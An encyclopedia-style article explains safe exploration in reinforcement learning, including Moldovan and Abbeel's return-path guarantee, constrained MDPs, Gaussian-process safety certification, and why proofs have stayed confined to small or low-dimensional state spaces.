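# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning, and why its guarantees have been confined to finite or low-dimensional state spaces

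## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm as it learns. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Many of reinforcement learning's best-known successes came in games and simulators, where a bad move does no harm. When a robot or a power-grid controller learns on the real system, the actions it tries can break things or hurt people.

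### Learning by trial and error

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. It is called "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Often it discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are attempts of limited length, and the system restarts after each one.

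*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) introduces the subject with the example of a model helicopter. The state might include the helicopter's position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, the actions are the settings of its controls, and the reward could measure how closely it follows a flight path. The learner has to fly because it does not know all the transition probabilities. If it did, it could work out a good policy on the ground. It also has to explore, which means trying actions that look poor on present evidence in order to learn from them, because one of them may turn out to be better than anything it has done so far.

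Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice helicopter pilot explores carefully. The pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it straight back down, and repeats this a few times before going slightly higher. The pilot tries the roll, pitch and yaw controls early, but always low enough that shutting the machine down would still land it safely. Ordinary exploration algorithms have no such caution built in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent, which learns which actions lead to high reward without building a model of its environment, will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one.

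Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the helicopter crashes is not enough, for two reasons that Ray, Achiam and Amodei give in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, nobody can compute the right size of penalty from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a careful policy does not prevent crashes while the agent is learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a smooth numerical penalty may be unable to represent a violation that is rare but catastrophic.

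### A place in AI safety

Safe exploration is a standard problem in AI safety research largely because of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed machine learning systems. Two of them, side effects and reward hacking, arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight arises when the right objective is impractical to check often. Safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions remain problems even when the objective is correct, because the agent acts on too little knowledge. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

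Amodei and colleagues observed that common exploration rules do nothing to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some of the time, while R-max treats anything the agent has not tried as maximally rewarding, which steers the agent towards the unknown. Engineers could often get by with a hard-coded override, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid.

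For the harder cases, Amodei and colleagues outlined six approaches. An agent could optimise a more cautious objective than average reward, such as worst-case performance. It could start from expert demonstrations, or explore mostly in simulation, so that it has less to learn in the real world. It could explore freely within a region where even the worst action does limited harm. It could take actions from which a trusted policy could recover, such as a dive that the policy could pull out of in time. Or it could refer risky actions to a human, provided they are not too frequent or too fast for the human to judge. Most later methods use one or more of these approaches.

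### Three meanings of "safe"

These approaches do not specify exactly what an algorithm should guarantee. Three requirements recur in the literature, and proving that an algorithm meets one does not generally prove that it meets another.

The demand that Moldovan and Abbeel make is a way back. Suppose that somebody recalls the helicopter at a time $T$. The exploring policy $\pi_o$ counts as safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ would then bring the machine home with at least a chosen probability $\delta$:

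$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[\,p_{\text{home}}(\pi_o,\pi_r,P)\,\big]\ \ge\ \delta .$$

Here $p_{\text{home}}$ is the chance that the helicopter ever gets home if it flies by $\pi_o$ until the recall at $T$ and by $\pi_r$ afterwards, and if $P$ is the true dynamics. The average runs over all the dynamics that the agent still considers possible, weighted by its belief $\beta$ in each. In an ergodic environment, one where every state can be reached from every other, the condition holds automatically, since no mistake there is permanent. A helicopter that can crash does not live in such an environment. (Many later papers use $\delta$ the other way round, for the permitted probability of failure.)

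A second demand is that, with high probability, the agent visit no unsafe state. The chance that every state $s_1, s_2, \dots$ along the path lies in a set of safe states must be at least $1-\delta$. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, work with a demand of this kind. Their simulated rover must cross terrain whose safety it does not know beforehand without taking a single unsafe step. To do this, it must also avoid states that are safe now but from which it cannot stay safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the states that satisfy the constraints now from the states from which a given policy will go on satisfying them. A helicopter two metres up and falling fast is undamaged, but it is outside the second group if no control input can stop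 the fall in time.

An agent can meet either demand, staying in safe states or keeping a way back, without meeting the other. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a skier who must not go down into a valley that has no lift. The skier may reach the bottom unharmed and still have no way back. A helicopter that flies just above spectators' heads and returns to its pad has kept a way back but passed through plainly unsafe states. Ray and colleagues object to defining safety as reversibility because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A delivery aircraft, for instance, has to drop parcels that it cannot take back.

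The third demand is a cost budget, and it comes with a model of its own. A constrained MDP, or CMDP, is an MDP with a second signal, a cost $c$, kept separate from the reward $r$. The agent must solve

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d ,$$

where $d$ is the budget for one episode. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, give the example of a robot that pays a cost of 1 for each collision. Ray and colleagues proposed the constrained MDP as the field's standard formalism, and much of the work with deep neural networks uses it. One attraction, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing algorithms carry over with little change. The price is that an expectation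 covers safety only on average.

A policy can meet a budget on expected cost and still fail a requirement that every state in an episode be safe with high probability, or the reverse. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, each step that the helicopter spends too close to a person has a cost of 1, and the budget is $d=1$. Suppose also that at least 99% of episodes must contain no unsafe state. A policy that spends four steps too close in 20% of episodes and none in the rest has an expected cost of $0.2\times4=0.8$, which is within budget, but only 80% of its episodes are free of unsafe states, well short of the requirement. A policy that spends 150 steps too close in 1% of episodes and none in the rest meets the 99% requirement, but its expected cost is $0.01\times150=1.5$, which exceeds the budget.

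The probability of entering any unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace the every-state demand with a budget for the expected number of unsafe steps. To be 99% sure of safety in this way, the designer would set the budget at 0.01. This is stricter than necessary, because it would exclude the policy with the rare long lapses, which was acceptable at 99% but has an expected cost 150 times the budget. The method also needs undiscounted costs, because with a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at the end of a 200-step episode counts for only about 0.13 of a step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that, with a suitable choice of cost, meeting the budget guarantees the required probability of safety, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

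### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Each of these demands can apply only to the policy that training produces or to every policy the agent runs during training. A helicopter that crashes in 400 of its first 1,000 flights and then never again has a safe final policy, but it did not explore safely. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026), the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general is that the intermediate policies must also be safe. In the constrained MDP, this requirement becomes a budget that the policy of each training episode must meet.

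Much of the field aims for less than safety throughout training. A table in the survey by Wachi and colleagues shows whether each algorithm has a proof of safety during training, after convergence, or neither. Of the listed algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has a proof that covers training. Such proofs are much more common where the constraint applies at every step. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, to measure safety empirically. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced its release. They score the final policy's costs separately from the average cost over all of training, so that low costs at the end don't obscure high costs earlier.

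Small risks add up over a training run. Suppose that every training policy meets a budget of 0.05 crashes per episode by crashing once in twenty flights. Over 200 flights the learner can expect ten crashes, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 28,500. Even a policy that is safe in 99% of episodes has only a 13% chance of completing 200 without a crash. It therefore matters whether a stated probability covers one episode or all of training, and what event it describes. The theorem in *ActSafe* shows that, with high probability, the budget holds in all training episodes at once, but the budget limits only the expected cost, so an episode can still contain a collision.

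Crashing usually lowers reward, so it is not obvious why an agent that maximises reward would also need safe exploration methods. On the forum LessWrong, a user named evhub answered by distinguishing exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. An agent has its own reasons to be careful within an episode, but the training algorithm has to add exploration across episodes deliberately, giving up reward now for data that will help later. In evhub's view, safe exploration research tries to make this second kind less damaging. Aray, who had worked on Safety Gym, largely agreed but expected the boundary between episodes to fade, and the distinction with it. Another commenter thought the problem reduced to learning with little regret, meaning little total reward lost compared with the best policy, since a catastrophe would account for most of the loss. That works only if somebody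 has set the right penalty for a catastrophe, which is the difficulty Ray and colleagues raised.

### Judging a state before visiting it

To stay safe during training, the agent must use measurements from states it has visited to judge whether unvisited ones are safe. It must therefore assume that nearby states behave alike, an assumption that usually takes one of two forms in proofs.

The simpler assumption is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast a function can change as its input changes. Suppose the learner is testing how fast the helicopter can safely descend. It descends at 1 metre per second, pulls up, and finds that it had 2 metres of height to spare. If the spare height can shrink by at most 4 metres for each extra metre per second, the learner can certify every speed below 1.5 metres per second as safe without testing the others. If the true rate is only 2, the learner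 has been too cautious, because speeds up to 2 metres per second would have been safe. If the true rate is 8, the spare height could run out at 1.25 metres per second, so some of the speeds it certified may be unsafe.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an error bar $\sigma(x)$ at every point $x$. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common kernel gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, and the similarity decreases smoothly with the distance between inputs. With a length scale of 1 metre per second, descents at 1 and 1.5 metres per second have a similarity of 0.88, while descents at 1 and 4 metres per second have a similarity of 0.01.

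Suppose that before any test the model predicts zero spare height at every speed, with an error bar of 1 metre. After the single test above, assuming its measurement is exact, the prediction at 1.5 metres per second rises to about 1.76 metres and the error bar shrinks to 0.47. Under a cautious rule, a speed is certified only if the prediction minus two error bars is above zero. At 1.5 metres per second the difference is 0.82 metres, so the learner may try that speed. At 4 metres per second the test barely changes the prediction and the error bar is still about 1 metre, so the learner may not try it.

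Turchetta and colleagues use a Gaussian process in this way to model an unknown safety function, while As and colleagues use one to model the dynamics, meaning where each action leads. The latter's proof requires the true dynamics to lie within a known multiple of the error bars everywhere, with high probability. The error bars are reliable only if the kernel suits the function, and the designer chooses the kernel before learning starts. Some prior knowledge of this kind is unavoidable, and the novice pilot also has some, knowing already that a fall from ten centimetres does no harm.

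### The claim about scale

Moldovan and Abbeel ran their method on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares, or 5,000 states. More than a decade later, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that methods with theoretical guarantees still often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to ensure safety during learning. As and colleagues say that keeping an explicit set of safe policies limits a method to low-dimensional policies such as PID controllers, a standard industrial design with three adjustable numbers. Both groups present new algorithms meant to close the gap between guarantees and scalability.

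The two descriptions concern slightly different quantities. A PID controller is small because its policy has few parameters, whatever it controls. The dimension of a state space is how many numbers describe the state, such as two for a pendulum or thousands for a camera image. The claim about state spaces is that published methods with a proof of safety during training scale only to those that are finite or have few dimensions.

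## Keeping a way back: the method of Moldovan and Abbeel

Most exploration algorithms that come with a proof send the agent towards whatever it knows least about, which is sensible only if it can always come back. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives one of the best-known proofs. Its agent plans with a model in which every action it has not tried often enough leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. By following this plan, the agent either collects close to the best possible reward or soon tries one of these actions and learns from it. Once it has tried an action often enough, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the frequencies it has observed.

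In the proof, "often enough" means at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ times, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the planning horizon, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\varepsilon$ the error the designer will tolerate. For 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 64 trillion tries of each action in each state. Learners usually need far fewer in practice, but if the action wrecks the helicopter, even a second try is impossible. Brafman and Tennenholtz considered repetition unavoidable, because a learner without prior knowledge cannot tell that an action is good until it has tried the alternatives in the same state and compared them.

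Brafman and Tennenholtz's theorem holds in an environment with traps, but it guarantees very little there. Its benchmark for the agent is the best reward that a policy can secure from the worst starting state. If one state is a wrecked helicopter that earns nothing, the benchmark is zero, and an agent that crashes on its first flight meets it. Brafman and Tennenholtz thought their results were interesting mainly where every state can be reached from every other.

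Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, put the dependence into a formula. They define the diameter $D$ of an MDP by taking, for each pair of states, the expected travel time from one to the other under the best policy for that trip, and then picking the longest of these times. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, their algorithm's regret after $T$ steps is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

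$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)} .$$

A wrecked helicopter can't fly again, so $D$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. A better algorithm would not fix this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. The agent needs either some prior knowledge or somebody to ask. Moldovan and Abbeel give it prior knowledge as a belief about the dynamics.

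The word "ergodic" has several meanings in this literature. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Jaksch and colleagues call such an MDP "communicating". Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, cite a stricter textbook definition, under which every fixed policy must end up circulating in a single group of states. They also apply the word to rewards, where it means that the average over many runs equals the average along one long run. Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that somebody in the crowd destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the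 direct route makes an average of only 99 deliveries, worth 8,910 points, before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

### Trusting the best estimate

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) had already proposed a way to explore without getting trapped. The method was meant for industrial plants, and its test problem was a simplified gas turbine whose state is two numbers, the fuel level $f$ and the strength $h$ of a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. The controller can change the fuel by 0.05 per step. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5. A step is "fatal" if its reward is below −1.

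At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 5, the turbine earns a reward of 2.31, about twice the average that the best policy achieves, but it can no longer avoid failure. If the controller cuts the fuel at once, the humming rises to 8.5 and the reward falls to 0.11. After a second cut, the humming is 13.6 and the reward is −4.67. Every other sequence of actions also turns fatal by the second step. Hans and colleagues call a state "supercritical" if failure has not yet happened but no policy can prevent it. In a "critical" state, the agent can still escape, but at least one available action would be a fatal or irrecoverable mistake.

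Their agent has a backup policy that returns it to familiar states. This can be the plant's existing controller or a learned policy that maximises the lowest future reward instead of the sum of rewards. The agent also learns a safety function that estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took a given action and then switched to the backup policy. It explores outwards level by level, taking only actions classed as safe by this function. In the simulation it never caused a fatal step, and the policies computed from its data earned between 1.132 and the optimum of 1.166 per step.

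Moldovan and Abbeel object that this approach judges safety by the best available estimate and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. The safety function was a quadratic curve fitted to earlier observations, and such a curve gives a value even far from the data. Hans and colleagues themselves listed error estimation for the safety function and high-dimensional state spaces among their open questions.

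### What δ-safe means

Moldovan and Abbeel put the uncertainty into the definition of safety itself. Written out in full, their condition for a safe outing is

$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad E_\beta\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big]\ \ge\ \delta .$$

$E_\beta$ is the average over the agent's belief, and the two expectations inside it together give $p_{\text{home}}$, the chance of getting home. $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent then reaches its home state $s_0$ and 0 otherwise. A policy $\pi_o$ that satisfies the condition is called "δ-safe".

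The recall comes at a random time, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, where $\gamma$ is also the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ it comes after about 100 steps on average, and with $\gamma=0.999$ after about 1,000. The designer chooses $\delta$. Setting it to 1 is usually too strict, because almost any physical system has a tiny chance of being broken by an unlucky sequence of events.

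### Three simpler definitions that fail

Labelling states, or state-action pairs, as safe or unsafe and keeping the agent away from the unsafe ones would be more convenient, but it does not work in general. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a small MDP in which two policies begin with the same action and use the same intermediate state. One policy then alternates between two actions and is safe at a level of 0.8. The other repeats a third action and is certain to end in a state with no exit. The shared state is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because safety also depends on how often the agent takes a risk. Suppose that each pass along a ledge has a 1% chance of dropping a rover into a pit, and that $\delta=0.95$. A plan that uses the ledge five times, including the way home, leaves a 95.1% chance of return and is acceptable, but a sixth pass lowers the chance to 94.1%, which is below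 $\delta$.

In the formula for δ-safety, "there exists a return policy" comes before the average over possible worlds, because the agent has to choose a single policy without knowing which world is the true one. Imagine a valley with two tunnels, one leading home and the other into a shaft, and suppose the agent gives each arrangement a probability of one half. A return policy exists in both possible worlds, so a definition that only required the agent to be sure that some way back exists would count the valley as perfectly safe. But the agent does not know which of the two policies to follow, and whichever it picks has an even chance of killing it.

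That policy may still gather information on the way. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies agents that must reach a target with certainty in every one of a finite list of possible worlds. One example has three worlds and three final guesses, each correct in only one world. The agent can first take two test actions whose outcomes reveal which world it is in, so a policy that tests before it guesses succeeds in all three. In the valley, a lamp at the mouth of the tunnels would likewise show the agent which world it is in.

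The last shortcut is to replace the belief with its average and plan in the single MDP whose transition probabilities are the expected ones. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely worlds in which repeating one action is unsafe, although it is safe in the averaged MDP. Averaging treats a fixed but unknown fact as if it were decided again at random at every step. A gate that is either always locked or always open becomes one that opens on half of all attempts, so in the averaged MDP an agent that keeps pushing eventually gets through.

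### Why the exact problem is hard

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm for it would also efficiently solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard problem of that class, 3SAT, into a question about safe return. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three entries, where every entry is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one entry true in every clause.

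In the corresponding MDP, the way home from a state S to a state D passes through the clauses one after another. At each clause the agent chooses one of three states, one for each entry, and it can move on from that state only if the entry is true. The belief gives every assignment of truth values the same probability. Suppose the agent leaves its home D and waits at S until it is recalled. A way home then exists in at least one possible world exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. With $m$ variables, one such assignment is enough for a return probability of $2^{-m}$, so an algorithm that could decide whether the outing is safe at that level could also solve 3SAT.

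The published construction also lets the agent stay at D, where it is trivially safe, so strictly the argument shows that it is hard to check whether a given outing is safe. Removing that option closes the gap. The difficulty comes from the uncertain dynamics. In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel had shown by a different reduction that the problem is NP-hard even when only the transition probabilities are uncertain, and that it becomes an ordinary linear program once they are known. Van der Vegt and colleagues study a related problem that can be solved efficiently for two possible worlds. For an arbitrary number of worlds, it is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP, and the winning policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of worlds.

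### A bound the agent can compute

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hard computation by replacing the return probability with a lower bound that is easy to compute. If the bound is at least $\delta$, so is the true probability. The agent may reject some safe policies, but it never accepts one that is unsafe under its belief.

The replacement does use average transition probabilities, $p = E_\beta[P]$, and makes up for their optimism with a penalty on every uncertain action:

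$$\sigma_{s,a} \;=\; \sum_{s'} E_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-p_{s,a,s'}\big)\big].$$

For each possible next state $s'$, this is the average amount by which the true probability of the transition falls short of its expected value, counting only the worlds in which it does fall short. If the agent knows an action's outcome probabilities exactly, the penalty is zero. The theorem covers any total reward whose expected value lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, as a probability of getting home does. For every policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$,

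$$E_\beta E^{P}_{s,\pi}\sum_{t} R_{S_t,A_t}\;\ge\;E^{p}_{s,\pi}\sum_{t}\big(E_\beta[R_{S_t,A_t}]+\sigma_{S_t,A_t}\big).$$

On the left is the true quantity, averaged over all possible worlds. On the right is the value of one ordinary MDP.

In one of the 2012 paper's test grids, for example, the agent has stepped down a ledge, and its only way back leads over a square it has not seen. The square has one of five equally likely heights, one of which is too high to climb, so the way back is open with probability 0.8. If it is closed, the agent stays where it is. The probability of moving home is 1 in the open world and 0 in the closed one, averaging 0.8. It falls short of that average only in the closed world, by 0.8, which contributes $0.2\times(-0.8)=-0.16$. The probability of staying put averages 0.2 and falls short of that by 0.2 in the open world, which contributes $0.8\times(-0.2)=-0.16$.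 The two contributions sum to $\sigma=-0.32$.

Let $v$ be the computed chance of getting home from below the ledge. Each attempt costs the penalty, reaches home with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was:

$$v=-0.32+0.8\times1+0.2\,v ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=0.6 .$$

The estimated risk of failure is thus 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2. Without the penalty, the equation would be $v=0.8+0.2\,v$, which gives $v=1$. Returning would look certain because in the averaged model the agent could keep trying, with an independent 80% chance of success each time.

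The doubling comes from a simplification in the proof. The exact correction multiplies each deviation $P-p$ by the value of the next state in the same world and then averages. In the example, home is worth 1 in both worlds, so the deviations for that transition cancel and only the −0.16 for staying put remains. The equation then gives 0.8, the true probability. But the exact correction depends on the policy, which the agent has not yet chosen. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore assume the worst case, in which the next state is worth 1 whenever the transition is less likely than average and 0 whenever it is more likely.

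For a single passage that is open with probability $p$, the same calculation gives $v=1-2(1-p)$. To meet a safety level of 0.98, the agent must be 99% sure that the passage is open. If it is less than 50% sure, the bound is negative and useless. The losses add up along a route, so for ten independent passages in a row, each open with probability 0.99, the bound is 0.8, while the true chance of return is 0.904.

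### Planning the return before the outing

With this bound the agent can plan in two stages. It first plans the return by finding the policy with the highest total reward in an MDP that has the average transition probabilities, a reward of 1 for reaching home, and the penalty $\sigma$ for each step elsewhere. This gives a return policy and, for every state $s$, a guaranteed lower bound $v_s$ on the chance of getting home from there.

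The agent then plans the outing as a constrained MDP. The objective is the expected reward plus an exploration bonus $\xi$, a fictitious reward for visiting what it does not know. The constraint demands an expected safety of at least $\delta$, counting $v_s$ for the possibility of a recall in state $s$ and the penalty for uncertain steps on the way out. This is a linear program. Its unknowns $n_{s,a}$ are the expected discounted numbers of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

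$$\max_{n\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a} n_{s,a}\,(r_{s,a}+\xi_{s,a})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} n_{s,a}\big((1-\gamma)v_s+\gamma\,\sigma_{s,a}\big)\ \ge\ \delta ,$$

together with one equation per state, which requires the agent to leave a state as often as it arrives there, apart from the start and the discounting. The share of each action in a state's total is the probability with which the policy takes it. Solutions usually mix several actions, and in early experiments this produced aimless random walks, so Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent take whichever of the proposed actions is best for safety.

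The agent carries out only one action of the plan. It then observes the outcome, updates its belief, recomputes $p$ and $\sigma$, and solves both problems again. It repeats this cycle until nothing is left to explore. The method works with any exploration rule that uses a bonus, including R-max. It also allows further constraints, such as requiring that return be possible within a fixed number of steps, or that the agent stay within a given set of states with a certain probability.

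In the published algorithm, the agent's current position becomes the new home each time it plans, so the probability $\delta$ applies to each plan separately. At $\delta=1$ the guarantees combine to cover the whole run, because an agent that can always get back to its previous position can retrace its way to the start. At $\delta=0.98$ no theorem limits the risk over a run of thousands of plans. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) addresses this by dividing one total failure probability among all the steps. Dividing a total of 0.02 equally among 15,000 steps would allow each step a failure probability of about 1 in 750,000.

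### A simulated rover on Mars

The first experiments used grids whose squares had random heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the squares around it. Moldovan and Abbeel generated grids from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 squares and made some squares inaccessible to vary how easily an agent could get stuck. Agents with a safety constraint uncovered more of the map than those without one, because an agent stuck in a pit can't explore any further.

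For a more realistic test, they simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Martian terrain, divided into a grid of 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could drop 20 metres from one square to the next but climb at most about 1.75 metres. Its prior belief about the terrain's height came from satellite measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and its own sensors were much more precise at close range. If the next square is 1.2 metres higher in the satellite data, the measurement error alone leaves about a 6% chance that the rover cannot make the climb.

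Each simulation ran for 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover learned by the drop in its height map's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

| Exploration | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, $\delta=0.98$ | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| Safe, $\delta=0.90$ | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| Safe, $\delta=0.70$ | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

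The unconstrained rover promptly got stuck in a crater. The safe rover learned more than twice as much at the strictest setting and eleven times as much at the loosest. A level of 1 was impossible because, under the rover's belief, no height was ever certain. Moldovan and Abbeel also tested the constraint with average transition probabilities and no penalty. Even at a level of 0.98, this version did as badly as having no constraint, so the penalty mattered in practice as well as in the proof. These results come from a single patch of ground, and they measure what the rover learned, not how often a rover at each setting became unable to return.

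At 5.86 seconds per step, planning for the whole run takes about 24 hours at a safety level of 0.98, compared with less than 7 hours without the safety constraint. This is fast enough for a rover that drives 20 metres in each step, but too slow for a helicopter, which needs new commands many times a second.

### What the method needs and what later work kept

Both planning problems need a complete list of states. The linear program has an unknown for every pair of state and action, so the Mars grid, with eight directions of movement, already requires about 40,000 unknowns. In the workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel expected a fast implementation to handle 10,000 states or more. That is enough for a grid of positions on a map, but a helicopter's state also includes its velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and each added variable multiplies the number of grid cells. Moldovan's doctoral thesis,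 *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, treats continuous systems without listing their states. It models their dynamics with a mixture of linear models and bases exploration on optimism about the unknown, the principle behind R-max.

The method also needs a belief over transition probabilities, and its safety depends on how accurate that belief is. If the satellite map were wrong by more than its stated error, the rover could satisfy the constraint at 0.98 and still have a much smaller chance of getting back. The belief must also cover places the agent has not visited. This was possible on Mars because the satellite had measured the heights, and the slope between two squares determines whether the rover can cross, but nobody has such a map for a helicopter.

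Turchetta and colleagues criticise the computation as demanding even for small state spaces. They kept the requirement of a return path but assumed that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so that it can search for the path among the states it has already certified as safe. According to *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), an agent that skips this check may wander onto a "safe island", a region that it knows to be harmless but from which it knows no safe way back. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) again allow transitions to be random. They require a state to be safe itself, to offer a guaranteed return to the initial safe set through other safe states, and to be reachable without any risk of landing outside the safe states. However, their agent knows all the transition probabilities and has to learn only which states are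 dangerous, whereas in Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method the transitions were unknown. The theory of Shinde and colleagues covers finite state spaces, and they relax it for continuous ones.

Researchers in deep learning later used a return policy without proving that it was safe. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, describe the method of Moldovan and Abbeel as limited to small, discrete MDPs where exact planning is straightforward. They train two neural-network policies together, one for the task and a reset policy that brings the robot back to its starting position. Before the robot acts, the reset policy's value function estimates how well a return would go afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. This halved the number of manual resets on a simulated puck-pushing task, and cut it by a factor of ten for a running robot that could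 fall off a cliff.

But this value function is a learned estimate, like the safety function of Hans and colleagues, and early in training it can miss a dangerous state. Eysenbach and colleagues train several copies of it and can abort if any one copy gives a low value, which makes the robot more careful but does not guarantee safety. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead has the agent learn from labels to recognise irreversible states and penalises it for entering them, so it has to enter some of them to learn.

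A learned return policy can also fail to bring the agent back. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports how often such a policy succeeded on three simulated robots, starting from states a trained agent had reached. The success rate was 97 to 100% on two of the robots, but only 70 to 91% on a four-legged one called Ant. Under earlier methods that used the recovery policy whenever Ant was in danger, the robot kept returning to the same unsafe states. It fell between 38,000 and 55,000 times in training and did not learn its task.

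## Certifying states from nearby measurements

Another family of methods checks each state before the agent enters it, whereas a learned return policy can fail by leading through unchecked states. The agent measures a safety value where it stands, such as the firmness of the ground, and infers that nearby states are also safe. This requires a safe seed (one or more states known to be safe at the start), a threshold $h$ below which the safety value must not fall, and a limit on how fast that value can change from state to state.

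### Choosing among certified options

The family grew out of SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems in which the learner does not move between states, so it may try any option it has certified as safe, whatever it tried before. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses from a finite list of options and receives a noisy score for each choice. It should find the best option without ever trying one whose true score is below $h$. One application is therapy for spinal cord injuries, where the options are patterns of electrical stimulation and a bad one can hurt the patient. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) uses SafeOpt to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone, where bad settings can make the system fail.

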